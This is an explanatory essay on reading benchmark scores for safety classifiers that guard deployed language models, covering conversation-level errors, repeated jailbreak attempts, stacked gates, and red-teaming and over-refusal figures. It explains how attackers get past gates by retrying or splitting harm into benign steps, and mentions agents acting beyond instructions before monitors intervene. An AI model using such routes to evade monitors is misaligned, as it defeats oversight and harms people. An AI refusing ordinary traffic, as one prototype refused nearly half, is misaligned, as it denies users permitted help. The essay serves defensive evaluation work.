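Operators also need to notice when a threshold has stopped working. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that keep their old threshold after an update to the language model they monitor. It counts a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A lower false-positive rate may mean that all scores have dropped and the probe is missing more violations, even though it can look like an improvement.

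Monitoring the traffic as a whole may not be enough. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested a toxicity classifier on texts from a different hate speech dataset. The measure of overall change rose but stayed below its alarm level, while measures of the classifier's risk of error rose substantially. Retraining with difficult examples then reduced the amount of toxic text the classifier missed.

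## Reading a benchmark score when the classifier guards a deployed model

A detection benchmark labels each text as a separate case. A classifier guarding a chatbot checks successive messages in the same conversation, usually alongside other safeguards, and a user it blocks can try again. Whether a missed message does harm also depends on what the user does with the answer. So even a benchmark that matches the operator's traffic doesn't directly give the error rates users will experience.

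### Errors over a whole conversation

If errors are independent, a gate with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per message interrupts about 2 percent of harmless 20-message conversations (1 − 0.999²⁰). If the million-message service has 50,000 such conversations a day, the gate interrupts about 1,000 of them.

Flags within a conversation are rarely independent, because a conversation tends to stay on one subject and some gates rescore the earlier text along with each new message. Whatever the dependence, between 0.1 and 2 percent of conversations are interrupted. The share is lowest if the gate flags every message in a few conversations and none in the rest.

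Clustering lowers the share of conversations interrupted but can make the gate nearly unusable for some people. Suppose 1 percent of conversations are about chemistry, and the gate flags 5 percent of the messages in them and 0.05 percent of all other messages. The overall rate is still 0.1 percent per message, and the share of conversations interrupted falls to 1.6 percent, but the gate interrupts 64 percent of the chemistry conversations. He and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their probe, which does worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

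Attacks can also develop over several messages. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6 percent of short attack prompts and, at the same threshold, 26.3 percent of conversations that began innocently or ambiguously and later turned malicious. It also flagged 11.5 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The published rates are consistent with a sample of only 61 such harmless conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 22 percent.

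A correct flag can still come too late. A test with one label per conversation may count a flag on the fifth message as a success, even though the user has already received the first four answers.

### Repeated attempts

If a gate catches a share r of violating messages and a user makes m independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − rᵐ

At 90 percent recall, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one past the classifier. At 99 percent recall, the chance is 10 percent for ten attempts and 63 percent for 100.

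Slight rewordings of one request tend to get similar scores, so ten of them are less likely to get a request past the gate than ten independent attempts. People who want to evade a gate also adapt to it, so recall on a fixed set of old attacks probably overstates recall against them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safety test that the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI ran this test on the model without its gates.

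An operator can also count flags per account. OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes thresholds on these counts that trigger a deeper automated analysis of the account and, in some cases, a human review. Suppose a service closes an account at its third flag. If the classifier has 90 percent recall, the user has a 27 percent chance of getting anything through before the account closes, compared with 65 percent over ten unrestricted attempts.

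The same rule penalizes innocent people who use the service a lot. Someone who sends 3,000 harmless messages a year through a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent can expect three false alarms, and has a 58 percent chance of getting at least three. The operator would need to let old flags expire, or have someone review an account before closing it.

### Several gates in series

OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse, and classifiers on its activations can pause an answer while a separate check runs. A fast classifier also passes messages about biology or cybersecurity to a guard model that reasons about the policy.

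How much a second gate adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Take two gates that each have a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both miss the same violating message is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

The chance that both flag the same benign message is 0.01² + ρ × 0.01 × 0.99. These give the following rates, depending on whether one flag is enough to block a message:

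| Correlation ρ | Recall, either flag blocks | FPR, either flag blocks | Recall, both flags needed | FPR, both flags needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 2.0% | 81.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 97.2% | 1.8% | 82.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% | 1.0% |

If a flag from either gate is enough to block, two independent gates raise almost twice as many false alarms as one. A fair comparison is with a single gate whose threshold is lowered until it raises as many false alarms as the pair. In the normal model, a single gate with a false-positive rate of 2 percent would catch 94.0 percent of violations. Two independent gates catch 99.0 percent, so the second is well worth adding. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair catches 94.5 percent and a single gate with the same false-positive rate as the pair would catch 92.5 percent. The two-point gain may not justify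 the extra computation.

A cascade that blocks only when both stages flag a message has far fewer false alarms, but its recall can't exceed that of its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold of their two-stage system low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal attack examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) measured what each layer added in an early Anthropic system, using a tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming exercise in which outsiders were paid to try to break the safeguards. Relying only on its own training to refuse, the model gave a harmful answer to 14 percent of these prompts. Adding a prompt classifier cut this to 2 percent, and adding a response classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent. So the prompt classifier stopped six in seven of the successful attacks, and the response classifier stopped three in four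 of the rest. We would also need the response classifier's recall on its own to work out how correlated the two classifiers' errors were.

Developers try to keep these correlations low. On jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers. They chose the weights for combining scores using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

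The gates are still unlikely to be fully independent. Anthropic's probe learned from much the same data as the separate classifiers, and another classifier supplied its labels. If the written policy leaves out some kind of harm, every gate trained on that policy may miss it.

### Harm that isn't in any single text

OpenAI notes in its analysis of cyberattack risks that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful workflow. Because each message is correctly labeled benign, even a classifier with an AUC of 1 would let them all through.

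One missed message may do little harm when the harm takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues model a dangerous process with N steps and assume a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, based on their most successful red-teamer. If a process needed detailed answers at ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. They call the model illustrative, and it is probably too optimistic, since partial answers can help and people can look things up elsewhere. Still, the acceptable miss rate for a ten-step process is very different from the rate for threats or insults, where each missed message does its full harm on its own.

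A gate can also fail after its classifier gets the answer right. In the same red-teaming exercise, one report appeared to show a complete defeat of the safeguards. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier had flagged the text. Timing matters even more with AI agents. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions outside its instructions while the agent works, and the company warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

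### What developers publish about gates in use

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, says that Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's researchers have published the most useful figures on real traffic, which the table shows beside figures from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A "serious failure" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

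| Gate | Test of recall | Result | Harmless or real traffic stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | Sample of red-teaming prompts | 0.5% succeeded | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic |
| Anthropic, chemical weapons (Sharma and colleagues) | Held-out synthetic attacks | 95% blocked | 0.38 points more refusals in 5,000 real conversations |
| Anthropic, last generation (Cunningham and colleagues) | 695,000 red-teaming queries | 13 serious failures | 0.073% of real queries |
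| Anthropic, exchange classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | 226,000 red-teaming queries | 2 serious failures | 0.038% of real queries |
| Anthropic, two-stage cascade (Cunningham and colleagues) | 569,000 red-teaming queries | 5 serious failures | 0.036% of real queries |
| Anthropic, cascade with probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | 198,000 red-teaming queries | 1 serious failure | 0.050% of real queries |
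| Google DeepMind, cyberattack probe (Kramár and colleagues) | Five sets of attacks | 2.4% to 42.5% missed | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, tested offline |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | Outside test of biology requests | 82.9% of harmful requests refused | 4.7% of benign test requests |

The prototype's success rate of 0.5 percent is impressive, but it has to be read together with the refusal rate. The prototype refused nearly half of its traffic, which is too much for a usable service.

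Cunningham and colleagues compare their newest system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent of queries with an earlier rate of 0.38 percent of conversations. The improvement looks more than sevenfold if the difference in units is ignored. When they measured the last-generation system by queries, it refused 0.073 percent, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. If conversations average five queries, 0.073 percent per query gives about 0.37 percent per conversation, so the difference in units could account for most of the gap. The two studies also used different policies and classifiers.

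The newest gate also had the lowest rate of serious failures, but that rate is based on a single failure. At the last-generation system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. There is far stronger evidence that the newest gate uses much less computation, about 3.5 percent of what the last-generation system needs.

The 0.05 percent includes every refused query, harmful or not, so it is in effect an upper limit on the false-positive rate. It doesn't measure how many violations got through.

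The Google DeepMind test included samples of past traffic but was run offline. The OpenAI figures come from SecureBio, an outside tester that wrote its own harmful and benign requests. Astra refused more of the harmful requests than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (82.9 percent, up from 66.2) and more of the benign ones (4.7 percent, up from 1). The test counts the model's own refusals as well as blocks, so it measures the whole system rather than the classifier alone. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor separately on deliberately hard cases, which can't give a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic either. The GPT-5.4 card describes the design of the cybersecurity monitor but gives no error rates for it.

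Other organizations download Meta's Llama Guard and run it on their own traffic, so a false-positive rate measured on one service wouldn't apply to another.

To judge how well a gate is working, an operator needs to know its recall on real violations in live traffic, the share of its flags that were correct, and the number of harmless users it interrupted. The table includes none of these figures. Recall is the hardest to get because someone has to find the violations the gate missed.

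### What "AUC 0.97, so safe to deploy" assumes

Suppose a team reports that its classifier has an AUC of 0.97 on a toxicity benchmark and is therefore safe to deploy as a gate. The conclusion needs all of these premises:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The classifier ranks the benchmark's positives above its negatives 97 percent of the time | Supported, if the test texts weren't in the training data |
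| The benchmark's labels match the operator's policy | Testable, by relabeling a sample |
| Recall is high enough at a false-positive rate the operator can accept | Testable, but doesn't follow from the AUC |
| The operator's traffic resembles the benchmark | Testable, and often false |
| No group of users gets far more than its share of the errors | Testable, with a false-positive rate for each group |
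| False alarms stay tolerable over whole conversations and several gates | Testable on the service's own logs |
| Recall holds up against people who try repeatedly | Unsupported; red-teaming can find failures but can't rule them out |
| Stopping the flagged messages prevents the harm | Unsupported, because the benchmark has no data on consequences |
| The results will still hold after the model, the policy or the users change | Unsupported until someone retests |

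The AUC supports only the first premise. He and colleagues provide a counterexample to the third premise. Their strong baseline had an AUC of 0.974, and their new method raised recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate by 35.55 percent. Recall can't exceed 100 percent, so the baseline's recall was at most 100/1.3555, or about 74 percent. At that false-positive rate, the baseline missed at least a quarter of the harmful exchanges. Under the normal model, it would miss about a third.

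A benchmark can understate a classifier's false-positive rate in deployment when its benign texts are too easy. Chu and colleagues report that their guard model for Taiwan had a false-positive rate of about 0.2 percent, compared with about 3.9 percent for the strongest competitor, a reduction of 94.9 percent. They drew their benign examples from prompts that automated tools had scored as low in toxicity. This saved a great deal of labeling, but it removed many of the prompts most likely to cause false alarms, so the rate on everything users send is probably higher.

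The operator may be right to deploy the classifier even if several of these premises fail. Stopping two thirds of violations could be a large improvement for a service that has no classifier. The operator would have to argue that the classifier does more good than harm at a particular threshold, which requires different evidence.

### Evidence that would justify a gate

The operator should start with a written policy that states what counts as a violation and what happens to a flagged message. The test labels and the classifier should both follow that policy. Martin and Roger found that guard models that take instructions can fail to follow them. They trained a model to recognize harmful requests, then asked it whether the user was French, and it still answered yes to the kinds of harm it had learned to flag. Further training on general instructions largely fixed the problem, but a team that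 tested only the original question would not have noticed it.

The operator should next report the operating point, with intervals. For example, if the gate caught 450 of 500 violating messages and flagged 20 of 20,000 benign ones at the chosen threshold, its recall is 90 percent (95 percent interval 87 to 92.5 percent) and its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent (0.06 to 0.15 percent). The operator should measure both rates for all the gates together, and count interrupted conversations as well as flagged messages. It should also state how harmful it assumed each type of error to be when it chose the threshold.

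The false positive rate needs to be measured on recent traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest gate on production traffic for a month in what they call a shadow deployment, where a gate typically scores live messages without acting on its decisions. Public data can be a poor substitute even when it consists of real chats. Cunningham and colleagues had set the thresholds of two earlier gates to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the gates then refused 0.073 and 0.038 percent of Anthropic's own traffic. WildChat overstated the refusal rate in this case, but in other tests thresholds set on public prompts produced too many false alarms.

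People can then read a sample of the flagged messages. If a gate flags 500 messages in a million and reviewers find 300 of them harmless, the false-positive rate is about 0.03 percent and the precision is 40 percent. Missed violations are much harder to find. In a cascade, reviewers could start with messages that the first stage escalated and the second cleared, which make up about 5.5 percent of traffic in Anthropic's newest gate. This would find only the second stage's misses, but violations should be more common among these messages than in the traffic as a whole.

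Evaluators need to report recall separately for each type of harm and each form of attack, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Kramár and colleagues ranked their classifiers by a weighted error rate in which false alarms on ordinary prompts counted most. One probe had a weighted error of 3.5 percent even though it missed 88 percent of the attacks in very long prompts. Another missed none of those attacks but had a weighted error of 4.5 percent, mainly because it flagged 6.5 percent of ordinary long prompts. An operator whose users paste in whole codebases would want to see both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on long prompts before choosing. Even within one class of weapons, the number of successful reports per question ranged from four to more than 30 across the ten questions in Anthropic's first red-teaming exercise.

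Finally, the operator needs a schedule for retesting, because what users send may change without the operator knowing. The operator should also retest after a change to the language model, the classifier or the policy, using old attacks as well as new ones. OpenAI, for example, tests each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests automatic shift alarms on four classifiers, including Llama Guard. The alarms detected 91.5 percent of the shifts and went off in 5.6 percent of the control runs, where nothing had changed. For Llama Guard, the figures were 95 and 3 percent. An alarm is therefore a good reason to retest early. But the alarms missed about one shift in 12, so the operator should also retest at fixed intervals, even when no alarm has gone off.

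### Why AUC still belongs in the report

One weakness of recall at a single threshold is that it is noisier than AUC. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.97 on a test set of 500 violating and 500 benign texts. The 95 percent interval for the AUC is about 0.01 either way. But under the normal model, uncertainty in the threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate is alone enough to put true recall between about 50 and 75 percent. A team using a test set of this size can therefore detect much smaller changes in the classifier with AUC than with recall.

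AUC also helps an operator tell whether a new threshold could fix a drop in a classifier's recall. It probably could if the AUC on the same labeled messages has stayed the same, but not if the AUC has fallen too.

The developer of an open guard model also has good reason to report AUC, because the developer can't know which false-positive rate each operator will accept. The full ROC curve would be even better, since each operator could read off the recall at the highest false-positive rate it accepts.

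Martin and Roger use AUC by default and switch to log-scaled AUC when a classifier is so good that ordinary AUC hardly distinguishes it from its rivals. A report on a classifier that guards a deployed model could give both measures next to the operating point. The AUC should be calculated on the service's own messages, labeled under its own policy, and the report should describe the benign texts, since easy ones raise the AUC.
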